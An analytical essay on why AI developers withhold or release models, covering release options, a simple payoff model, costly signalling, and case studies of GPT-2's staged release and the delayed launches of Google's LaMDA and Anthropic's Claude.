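# What AI developers' decisions to withhold or release models show about their incentives

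## Ways to release a model and what the choice can show about incentives

A company that has trained an AI model has to decide who outside the company may use it, and on what terms. Its options range from telling nobody that the model exists to publishing files that anyone can download, run and keep. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, citing fear of misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to offer its model Claude Mythos to the general public, citing similar concerns. Other developers have released models quickly, published no safety tests with them, or lost control of the files.

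A decision to release or withhold a model also affects people who never bought it. A model that writes convincing fraud or finds holes in software can hurt them, and the developer pays for only part of that damage, if it pays at all. The same model may help them defend themselves, so withholding it can hurt them too. It is an open question whether companies under commercial pressure will be cautious in proportion to the danger. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a note on an article in TIME, describes leading companies as increasingly restricting access to their most capable models. Outsiders seldom see the deliberations, so they have to infer a company's motives from what it did.

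### Weights, services and downloads

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that training sets and the model uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or alter it, for instance by training it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. So the main practical difference between forms of release is whether the developer shares the weights.

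*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places release options on a gradient from fully closed to fully open, with several levels in between. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, published the same year, uses that gradient and rejects the choice between "open" and "closed" as a false dichotomy.

With a hosted service, the developer keeps the model's weights on its own servers. Users send requests through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software query the model. The developer can monitor traffic, close accounts, tighten filters or shut the service down. This is the most reversible kind of release, but a shutdown doesn't erase the text and code the model has already produced, and a rival may have trained its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists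 distillation, theft and leaks among the ways outsiders obtain a comparable ability.

Gated access restricts use to applicants whom the developer approves. It works reasonably well on a hosted service, where the developer can revoke permission, but badly for downloaded weights. Solaiman points out that researchers share files within their circles, and the developer cannot see them do it. Developers can also gate specific abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

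In a staged release, a developer releases a model in steps, by model size, ability or user group, and is supposed to watch for trouble between them. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. A developer can reverse a step only while the model stays hosted, and a leak can end the plan early. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked twelve days later. The length of the interval also matters, since serious research on social effects takes, by Solaiman's estimate, at least weeks and sometimes years. Commey records that the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model eleven days after opening hosted access, which leaves little time for such research.

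In an open-weight release, anyone can download the model's weights, and the developer cannot later recall the copies. (A fully open release adds the training data and code.) Skilled users can remove the developer's safeguards, although the defaults may still stop casual misuse. Running a large model also requires expensive hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on one's own machines took at least eight high-end chips, worth about $200,000, before the cost of servers. Moonshot recommends at least 64 such chips for Kimi K3. These requirements are a real barrier for a lone fraudster but a trivial one for a government. The barrier also shrinks as computing gets cheaper, and the released weights will still be available then.

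A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish its weights later, but it cannot undo publication. Even a company with no interest in safety therefore has some reason to wait while it learns what its model can do.

### What a developer gains from release and from restriction

Revenue is the most obvious reason to release a model, and the time to earn it is short. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the US government's AI Action Plan, argued in June 2026 that a frontier model has to recoup its costs in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink, so every week of delay costs money. Willison (2026) reprinted the passage. Ball announced on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he was moving to that company, which gave him a stake in the matter, though possibly only after he made the argument. Researchers in the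 field describe the same pressure. One interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said, "Holding a model back is expensive," and added that the laboratories need to raise another $20 billion every year.

Release also brings users, and early users are worth more than late ones. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) give several reasons for this in *AI Safety and Competition*. Users' prompts and corrections supply data for improving the model, and customers build their work around it, which makes switching to another supplier harder. Open weights earn little directly, but they can make a company's format the standard on which others build, or make a competitor's paid product look overpriced. Meta has acknowledged that it benefits when Llama is widely adopted. A well-known model also helps with hiring, since many researchers like to work on things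 that people use and discuss.

How much a developer gains from restricting a model depends on what it restricts. A company that withholds the weights but sells hosted access gives up very little. According to Commey, controlled access protects subscription revenue, users' dependence on the service, the data they generate and control over products built on the model, and the company keeps these benefits whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. If the company doesn't offer hosted access either, it also loses the revenue from selling it.

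Withholding a model can still benefit its developer by keeping its methods secret. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, observed that companies give two reasons for not disclosing how they build models, that disclosure would weaken their market position and that it would endanger society. A single refusal serves both purposes, and an outsider cannot tell how much each contributed. Withholding can also bring publicity, because calling a model too dangerous to sell implies that it is impressive. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, called the decision on Claude Mythos an unusual stance for a company valued at around $380 billion and reportedly preparing to sell shares, but said it could pay off in the long run.

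A developer that hosts a model pays for the machines that run it, as Solaiman and colleagues note. If chips are scarce and the new model is expensive to run, a company that withholds it can use the same chips for older products or research, so it gives up less than the model's fame would suggest.

### The private payoff

Commey puts the developer's side of the decision into one line. For each release policy $r$, a private laboratory would maximise

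$$U(r) = \pi_r - \chi J_r$$

where $\pi_r$ is the profit the policy brings, $J_r$ is the harm that follows from it, and $\chi$ (the Greek letter chi) is the share of that harm that the laboratory internalises, meaning that it feels the harm as a cost of its own. The harm term adds up damage over all future dates and counts later damage for less. At the discount rate in Commey's illustrative baseline, harm a year away weighs about 70% as much as harm today.

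Suppose that open release earns a developer 100 and causes expected harm of 200, while restricted access earns 60 and causes expected harm of 20. Open release then brings 40 more in profit and 180 more in harm, so the developer chooses it only if the share of harm it internalises is below 40/180, or about 0.22. If restricted access earned 110 instead, the developer would restrict access whatever share it internalised, because restricting would bring both more profit and less harm.

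| Internalised share | Payoff from open release | Payoff from restriction earning 60 | Payoff from restriction earning 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 110 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 58 | 108 |
| 0.22 | 56 | 56 | 106 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | −100 | 40 | 90 |

In the last column, restricting the model is the developer's best option in every row. A developer with those profits would restrict even if it cared about nobody, so its choice doesn't show how much it cares. Where restriction earns only 60, restricting would show that the developer takes at least 22% of the harm into account.

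Even that inference assumes that outsiders know how much harm the developer expects, and they don't. If the developer privately believes that open release would do 1,800 in extra damage, where outsiders estimate 180, then a share of just over 0.02 is enough to make it hold back. A developer that expects great harm but gives it little weight can therefore behave the same way as one that expects less harm and gives it more weight. Regulators face the same difficulty. Choi and colleagues describe work by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles in which a tax on expected harm fails to produce the best outcome because the regulator cannot observe what developers believe about the danger.

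The internalised share also combines liability, reputation and conscience, which behave differently. Liability, the prospect of paying damages, works only where a victim can trace the harm to a particular model, which Solaiman warns is often difficult. Reputation responds to scandal, so it covers vivid harms better than diffuse ones. Conscience varies from person to person. In a survey Solaiman cites, about half of researchers in language processing held that professionals should bear responsibility for misuse of systems they had released.

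A company's legal form can raise the share $\chi$. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its proposal to sell stock to the public, explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally has the authority to elect a majority of the board. These arrangements don't set a value for $\chi$, though, and the stock sale would bring in a large group of new owners who will want a return.

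### How strongly a withheld model counts as evidence

Political scientists use the term "costly signal" for an action that tells observers something because it would hurt to fake. In October 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published a brief applying the idea to AI, with the release of language models as one of three case studies. The brief distinguishes four kinds of costly signal. A company can tie its hands by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink costs at the start, for example by building a testing facility. It can commit to costs that come later, such as those of continuing inspection. Or it can spend money up front on something that may earn it back, such as research into making models easier to interpret. CSET also cautions that not all signals are intentional and that companies may assess the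 costs differently from the governments watching them.

An observer can calculate how much a decision to withhold a model should change their view of the developer. Suppose the observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to be cautious or purely commercial. Suppose also that cautious developers withhold a certain kind of model 80% of the time, while commercial ones withhold it only 60% of the time because they want the subscription revenue and publicity. Among 100 developers of each type, 80 cautious ones and 60 commercial ones would withhold the model. If the company withholds it, the probability that the company is cautious therefore rises only from 50% to 80/140, or about 57%.

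If commercial developers had stronger business reasons to release their models, and so withheld them only 10% of the time, seeing a model withheld would raise the probability that its developer is cautious to 80 in 90, or 89%. This change comes entirely from how often commercial developers withhold models, since cautious developers behave as before. The commercial case for restriction therefore deserves as much attention as the stated reasons for it.

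Like withholding, release is stronger evidence about a developer's incentives when withholding is expensive. When withholding is cheap, a company that releases still has a 33% probability of being cautious, because cautious developers release a fifth of the time and commercial ones two fifths. When withholding is expensive, the probability falls to 18%.

If acts of restraint were independent of one another, an observer would need to see more than seven that required little sacrifice to learn as much as from one that required a large sacrifice. Successive decisions by one company are hardly independent, because the same management makes them under the same business model, so repeated small sacrifices provide even less evidence.

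### Too much release and too much restriction

In the worked example, the danger was that a developer would release a model openly when it should not. According to Commey, this happens because open release can win adoption, undercut a competitor or establish a standard, while the harm from misuse falls on third parties whom the laboratory does not insure. The opposite error follows from the same formula when restricting access is profitable. A laboratory that earns income from controlled access, and ignores the protection that outsiders could have built with the model, may restrict it more than the public interest calls for.

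Suppose a developer has a model for finding software flaws. Open release would earn the developer 60, cause harm of 30 and bring benefits of 150 to outsiders, mostly people repairing their own systems. Restricted access would earn it 110, cause harm of 5 and bring outsiders 20. Open release is better for society, by 180 to 125, but the developer restricts access because that earns it more and it ignores the benefits to outsiders. Caring more about harm would only strengthen that choice, since restricted access also causes less harm.

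Choi and colleagues state exactly when the two errors cancel out for a company without competitors. In their model a firm can deploy an AI system now or test it first and deploy later, and the system may turn out to be unsafe. The firm's timing matches the public interest if and only if

$$\frac{\text{harm to society} - \text{firm's liability}}{\text{firm's liability}} = \frac{\text{consumer surplus}}{\text{profit}}$$

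Consumer surplus is the value that users get beyond what they pay. Rearranged, the condition is that the firm should bear the same fraction of the harm as it captures of the benefit. If a developer collects 50 in profit from a product that gives its users another 200, it captures a fifth of the benefit and should bear a fifth of the harm. It will deploy too early if it bears less than that and wait too long if it bears more. If it bore all of the harm, it would be far too cautious. An internalised share of 1 is therefore the wrong ideal for a company that counts only its own profit as a benefit.

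Competition can also lead firms to release too early or too late. With two firms and an advantage for whoever moves first, each may deploy before it is safe for fear of losing the market to the other, though both would be better off if they could agree to wait. In some versions of the model, each firm deploys early only because it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues attribute to fear of missing out. But when the two systems share the same weaknesses and private testing is poor, a firm can learn a great deal by letting its competitor go first. Then both may wait, or only one may deploy, although they would be better off overall if both deployed and learned from the results. In the general model, firms deploy too early at lower probabilities that the technology is unsafe and hold back too much at higher ones. At very high probabilities, no firm deploys early, with or without competition.

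The model assumes that a firm can prevent further harm by withdrawing a system that proves unsafe. This is fairly accurate for a hosted service, but a developer can't withdraw weights once it has published them. A developer racing to publish weights would therefore risk harm that it couldn't stop in the model's second period.

Restricting a model gives less protection when people can find a substitute, meaning another model or tool that offers much the same ability. Commey treats the wait for a substitute as random, with a constant rate $\lambda$ for each group of users, so the chance of still having none after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. This is also the fraction of the model's usefulness that release would add for that group. Nobody has measured the real rates, but with the ones Commey assumes for illustration, a sophisticated attacker has a 61% chance of finding a substitute within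 a year and an ordinary defender has a 50% chance. Releasing the model after a year would therefore add a larger share of its usefulness for the defender than for the attacker. Casual misusers, who have almost no other route, would gain nearly the whole ability.

Commey also ran the full model over 2,048 combinations of assumptions to compare four policies. Open weights with safeguards was the best policy in 43.6% of the combinations. Giving selected defenders exclusive access for a period before open release was best in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so they should not be read as probabilities. Controlled access rose to 32.3% when Commey widened the ranges and fell to 7.7% when he narrowed them. But each policy was best under some assumptions, so neither openness nor restriction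 can be treated as the cautious choice in general.

### Five questions for the cases

The formula needs quantities that no outsider has. Five plainer questions get at the same things from the public record.

1. What did restraint cost the developer? Lost sales, users and market position count, and so does the length of the delay, given how fast a frontier model loses its value. The comparison has to be with what the company could really have done. A firm without enough chips to serve a model has not given up the revenue from serving it.

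2. Would commercial interest alone explain the choice? This amounts to setting $\chi$ to zero and asking whether the decision would have been the same. If so, the safety reasons may be perfectly sincere, but the decision is no evidence for them.

3. Who would have borne the harm? Customers can complain, sue or leave, so the market itself pushes a developer to protect them. Someone whose voice a fraudster imitates, or whose hospital loses its computers to an attack, has no contract with the developer and often no way to learn which model the attacker used.

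4. Did restraint survive a rival's release? Some of the interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* thought that no developer can afford to withhold while competitors deploy. A developer that gives way is not necessarily abandoning its principles, however. If the rival's model is a close substitute, continued restraint protects few people, and even a very cautious company might release. Giving way to a much weaker rival, or to one whose model does something else, is more telling. The time available is short in any case: Commey cites the UK's AI Security Institute as finding in July 2026 that leading open-weight systems matched the hacking ability of closed ones released four to seven months earlier.

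5. Did developers with different stakes act alike? A seller of hosted access earns from restriction, a platform company gains when its model becomes the standard, and a cloud provider can profit either way. Laboratories inside large technology companies may also find it easier to keep a model to themselves than small firms that need the sales. If companies with similar models split along these lines, incentives are the likely explanation. If they agree in spite of them, a shared view of the danger becomes more plausible, though so does shared pressure from a government or from public opinion.

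### The decisions that nobody announced

All five questions can be answered only if somebody knows that a decision was made. At the closed end of Solaiman's gradient, only a small group within the company knows that a finished model exists. The developer may have shelved it because it frightened the staff, because it was too expensive to run or because a better one was nearly ready, and has no duty to tell anyone which. Releases are public almost by definition, so the record contains nearly all of them but an unknown fraction of the decisions to withhold.

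That fraction is unlikely to be a fair sample. The public learns that a model was withheld when the developer announces it, when an employee or journalist reveals it, or when the model is released later and its history is disclosed. Developers can have commercial reasons for announcing that they withheld a model. In the earlier example, cautious developers withhold 80% of the time and commercial ones 60%. If the cautious ones announce only half of their refusals, while the commercial ones, who withhold partly for the publicity, announce them all, an observer who sees an announced refusal should put the probability that the developer is cautious at 40%, lower than before the announcement. If the announcement habits were reversed, the same event would raise the probability to 73%, and nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

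Published explanations fill few of these gaps. Bommasani and colleagues scored ten major developers on transparency in 2023 and found that most did not explain how or why they had made certain release decisions. Developers that published weights were consistently more open about their work than those that did not, so the more restrictive companies were also harder to study. The average score, out of 100, rose from 37 that year to 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) then reported a fall to 40 and commented that major companies try to avoid the lowest ranks but lack incentives to be highly transparent.

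Commey compares the timing of five well-known releases and notes that five chosen cases cannot establish how common any pattern is. A longer list would have the same limit. Known cases can show what a particular company gave up and what it did when a competitor acted, but they cannot show what share of dangerous models developers quietly withhold.

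## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given a sentence or two, the model could continue in the same style for a page or more, but a good sample usually took a few tries, and some failures described impossible things, such as fires burning under water. Alongside *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI published a paper, code for generating text and a version of the model less than a tenth of the size. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

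OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. These uses would mostly have harmed strangers who read or received the text. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, but argued that withholding it would limit how many groups did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

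### Four sizes in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. Its plan to publish successively larger versions came in May, when it revised its stance on withholding, according to MIT Technology Review. The staged release therefore seems to have been partly improvised, although Commey calls it the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument.

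| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector, part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | 50% | First version of a report on social impacts, a template agreement for sharing models |
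| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Updated report and a stronger detector |

The largest weights came out on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

Before the May release, OpenAI weighed how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help that took, how soon others would publish something similar, and how much demand there was for harmless uses. It also looked for signs of misuse. In August it said it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, or a finding by one of its research partners, could change that plan.

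OpenAI's partners were teams at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the negotiated terms under which OpenAI gave them access to the larger models. Partners could not use the model commercially. They had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. The terms tightly limited OpenAI's liability but left the partner's unlimited.

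### What the tests found

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the non-profit Politiwatch studied whether readers believed news stories written by GPT-2. In their first experiments, a person picked the best of the model's attempts, as a propagandist might. In one group, 72% of readers judged these articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In August, OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version and said in the same post that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models.

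Their follow-up study, in October, used no human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, though the full model received 19 perfect scores and the 774-million-parameter model 14. No respondent wrote that a machine might have written the story, even though one from the 355-million-parameter model described two long nuclear wars between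 the United States and North Korea.

The test covered only one news topic and scored no real article for comparison, but OpenAI still cited the small gap between the two largest models as a reason to publish the full one. It was comparing the full model with one it had released in August. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter version, and 0.65 of those points had come with the August release. A developer that judges each release against its previous one can reach almost any level of ability through steps that each look small.

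Detectors of GPT-2's text fell short of the accuracy OpenAI thought they would need. OpenAI's first detector, which used the frequencies of single words and word pairs, correctly sorted human and machine text 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. A stronger detector reached about 95% on the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% or better. Suppose that 10,000 of a million posts are synthetic and a detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would catch 9,500 synthetic posts but also flag 49,500 genuine ones, so only about 16% of the flagged posts would be synthetic. At 99.9% accuracy, about 91% of them would be.

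The Middlebury team trained GPT-2 further on four sets of extremist writing and found that it soon produced propaganda consistent with each ideology. An existing detector missed most of this output but almost never mislabelled human writing, so even a few flagged texts from one account would be grounds for suspicion.

OpenAI also looked for misuse by monitoring websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or working plans. These people showed little technical understanding, and Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the discussion. They acknowledged that they could not see what criminal organisations or governments were doing, and knew that several governments had experimented with the model. The search took place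 before OpenAI released the full weights, so it could only suggest what would happen afterwards.

The evidence in November was therefore mixed. The extremism and detection results were reasons to keep waiting, and OpenAI released the model with neither problem solved. In favour of release, there was no visible misuse, the model's output was only slightly more credible than the August version's, people had built useful applications with the smaller models, and others could by then make their own version.

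### Copies made before the full release

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced a copy of GPT-2 in June 2019. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy estimated that the work had taken about 200 hours and €600 to €800, on top of free computing from a Google research programme, and planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave a convincing reason not to. After discussions with OpenAI and other researchers, Leahy decided not to publish them. The copy was much worse than the original. On three standard tests of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, and the copy scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. In the *Addendum* that reported these scores, Leahy doubted that the copy wrote as well as even the smallest version OpenAI had released, but believed its faults were easy to fix.

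In August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, replicated GPT-2, though they had never worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they adapted the code of GROVER, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and assembled their own version of the training data. Google provided the computing, which they estimated was worth about $50,000. Their model came close to OpenAI's results on most tests, and they put its weights online more than two months before OpenAI released its own.

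They argued that because so many people could copy GPT-2, withholding it mainly deprived those who wanted to defend against it, since the best detector of machine text was a model that could generate such text. OpenAI's results partly contradict this. Its strongest detector was built on a model that doesn't generate text. Anyone could also train a detector on the samples OpenAI had published in May, which numbered 250,000 for each model and sampling setting. But defenders lacked the full model's weights, which they needed to study what attackers might do by training it further.

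OpenAI's staged release delayed some groups more than others. People who could only download a finished model waited about six months for a rough equivalent of the full GPT-2, which OpenAI itself released after nine. Groups able to train their own waited less, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five that had replicated the model. For a well-funded government, the delay may have been trivial. OpenAI did delay casual misusers, but according to its own evidence, they were the people least able to do much with the weights.

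Withholding GPT-2 may even have led others to copy it sooner. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, suspected that there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had published the model, because people wanted to prove the company wrong. Clark had helped write the 2019 announcement and by 2024 was at Anthropic. He also estimated, doubling his figures to be conservative, that the cost of training such a model had fallen from $100,000 to $500 in five years. With costs falling that fast, no release policy for GPT-2 itself could have kept its abilities scarce for long.

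### Precaution, precedent or publicity

Waiting cost OpenAI very little money, because it did not begin selling access to its language models until 2020 and had no obvious way to earn much from a text generator that needed several attempts to produce a good page. The delay did limit outsiders who were building writing aids and code-completion tools, since they had to use smaller versions of the model.

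The decision hurt OpenAI's reputation. Clark recalled that researchers had called it odd marketing, a violation of academic norms and the "open" in the company's name, or a sign of naivety. But The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research could not progress sustainably without considering misuse. Another essay in The Gradient called on OpenAI to publish the model.

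The suspicion that OpenAI withheld the full model for publicity is hard to dismiss. The announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs, and nine months later the press still remembered the story well enough that The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) needed little explanation. The charge returned in 2026, when *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared Anthropic's handling of that model with GPT-2. But publicity doesn't easily explain the surveys, legal negotiations and detection work that OpenAI undertook after February, which took months and attracted far less attention than the original refusal.

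The evidence better supports the explanation that OpenAI wanted to set a precedent. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, and in its February post it presented GPT-2 as a case study for the field. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August. It said it had kept to its schedule anyway to give the community a test case of a complete staged release. By then, the delay was unlikely to be protecting anyone. The GROVER team followed OpenAI's example by staging its own release, and the company Hugging Face did so by holding back some of its models.

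However, setting a precedent for withholding models could also serve a laboratory's own interests. If other researchers accept that a laboratory may keep its best models private for safety reasons, that acceptance helps any laboratory that later wants to sell access to them. The 2019 record contains no evidence that OpenAI was planning this, but it was soon in a position to benefit.

### GPT-3 and the move to a hosted service

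In 2019 OpenAI, founded as a non-profit, adopted a "capped-profit" structure. Investors could now earn up to 100 times their money, according to an undated guide by Inkeybit. The company needed capital for ever larger training runs and had to offer investors some prospect of income.

GPT-3, the next model, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering access to it through an API but did not release the weights. Keeping the weights private helped OpenAI both earn revenue and control misuse, so the choice reveals little about its concern for outsiders.

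A hosted service also carried a risk that Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI had described seven months earlier, in November 2019. They had warned of a future API for producing synthetic text at scale, because easy interfaces let unskilled people do harm that had previously required programming. OpenAI responded by keeping control of the interface. In a review of the first two years, OpenAI wrote that misuse had often taken different forms from those it feared most, and that basic safety research had made its systems more useful commercially. Where safety research has that effect, a company will pay for it out of self-interest, at least for the problems its customers notice.

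### Judging the decision by what happened later

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI said it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power, and contrasted this with its later practice of learning from each system by deploying it. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reported that Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, objected to this account. He had a point, because OpenAI's description fits the February announcement better than the following months, when the company learned from deployment by publishing four sizes of the model in turn and studying each.

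Clark wrote that the feared harms did arrive, but mostly later and with much better models, and that they had been less serious than expected. This is good evidence that publishing GPT-2 was fairly safe, but weaker evidence that OpenAI should have known that in February 2019. Suppose observers at the time were evenly split between estimating a 2% chance of serious harm and a 20% chance. A harmless outcome should then raise confidence in the lower estimate only from 50% to about 55%, because it was likely under both estimates (98% and 80%). Even a 2% chance can justify waiting if the wait has few downsides and would prevent a good part of the harm.

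Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, warned against concluding that OpenAI had been foolish without working out exactly why the decision was a mistake. The better criticisms don't depend on how the decision turned out. Clark conceded that OpenAI had tested too few of its claims, since it had studied synthetic news but had run no experiment to support its warning about impersonation. OpenAI could also have asked other laboratories beforehand how close they were to a similar model. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that before the announcement OpenAI had not known whether or how quickly others would build one, and its case for delay depended on the answer.

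## Google's and Anthropic's chatbots before and after ChatGPT

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on a free public website. Google and Anthropic already had working chatbots that they had not opened to the public, and both opened them within four months. The market changed much more that winter than the models did, so the episode is a rough test of why the two companies had held back.

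### Google's unreleased chatbot

Google's chatbot began around 2018 as Meena, a side project of the engineer Daniel De Freitas. Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, joined later. The team enlarged the model and renamed it LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Fox Business in March 2023, reports that after Google described Meena in a 2020 research paper, the team asked to release it in limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until that year, said Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's published AI principles on safety and fairness. De Freitas and Shazeer also tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, a voice helper with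 more than 500 million monthly users, but executives stopped short of a public demonstration.

In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, played two recorded conversations at a conference, in which LaMDA answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Google later fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer, after he published conversations with LaMDA and called it sentient. Lemoine said the company had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at the 2022 conference but dropped the plan when his conclusions caused controversy inside Google.

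Google lost De Freitas and Shazeer over the refusals in late 2021, before ChatGPT came out. Pichai had asked them to stay but would not promise a release. They founded Character, whose role-playing chatbots reached the public the following year. Mustafa Suleyman, a former Google executive who now runs Microsoft's AI business, has since called LaMDA "ChatGPT before ChatGPT", according to ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*.

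Current and former employees told the Journal that executives also feared what a public demonstration could do to Google's reputation and to search advertising, which supplied most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, took in during 2022. A chatbot that answers questions directly gives users less reason to click on links, including paid ones, and publishers who lose that traffic will complain. At the start of February 2023, Fortune (2023) observed that Microsoft had an obvious use for a chatbot in its office software, while the benefits to Google were less clear. An established firm gains less from a new product that displaces its own sales, which economists call the replacement effect. A company in that position may hold back a chatbot whether or not it is dangerous, leaving people without a product they would have found useful.

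In December 2022, Google employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. They worried that LaMDA would give answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. In Gizmodo's account of the meeting, they contrasted Google with small startups that had little to lose.

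### Anthropic's account of the first Claude

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had about 50 staff when it built its first chatbot. In *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, Anthropic said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and "decided to prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments". It said it had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. It also said it generally did not publish its work on capabilities, to avoid speeding up progress in the field.

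Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put more weight on the fear of a race. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, reported that Amodei decided in summer 2022 to continue internal safety testing instead of releasing Claude, partly to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. In early 2025, at a Council on Foreign Relations event (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*), he said the company had delayed the release by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and unsure that it wanted to start a race. A year later, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he mentioned only the race and the time needed to build such systems safely. He said Anthropic waited until another company had released a chatbot, and by doing so "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI".

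Six months before Claude's release in March 2023 was September 2022, which roughly matches Perrigo's statement that ChatGPT appeared about three months after the decision. The wait was nine months or more if counted from the spring training run, but part of that time would have gone to ordinary preparation.

Amodei called the decision "well documented" in the 2026 interview. The documents are mostly Anthropic's own statements, and the earliest came more than three months after ChatGPT, when the company was about to sell Claude and had reason to present its late arrival as a choice. The people Perrigo interviewed, Amodei and nine senior employees, were also insiders. But Anthropic had published a research paper in April 2022 on training a helpful and harmless assistant, so it is easy to believe that a working model existed. At least one outsider who spoke with Amodei that October also recalled,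 well after the event, a policy of letting others release first. It is therefore fairly certain that Anthropic had Claude and did not release it, but the evidence for its reasons is largely its own word.

### From November 2022 to March 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| December | Google's leaders defend their caution to staff, then declare a "code red" |
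| January 2023 | Microsoft makes a $10 billion investment in OpenAI |
| 6 February | Google announces Bard, a chatbot powered by LaMDA |
| 7 February | Microsoft presents a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot |
| 14 March | Anthropic releases Claude |
| 21 March | Google opens Bard to the public |

Senior managers at Google became more willing to take risks in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, employees told Bloomberg (*Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, Insurance Journal, 2023). The managers reasoned that the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an "experiment". They still needed the support of the ethics staff, and that month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, called a meeting of the group responsible for upholding the AI principles.

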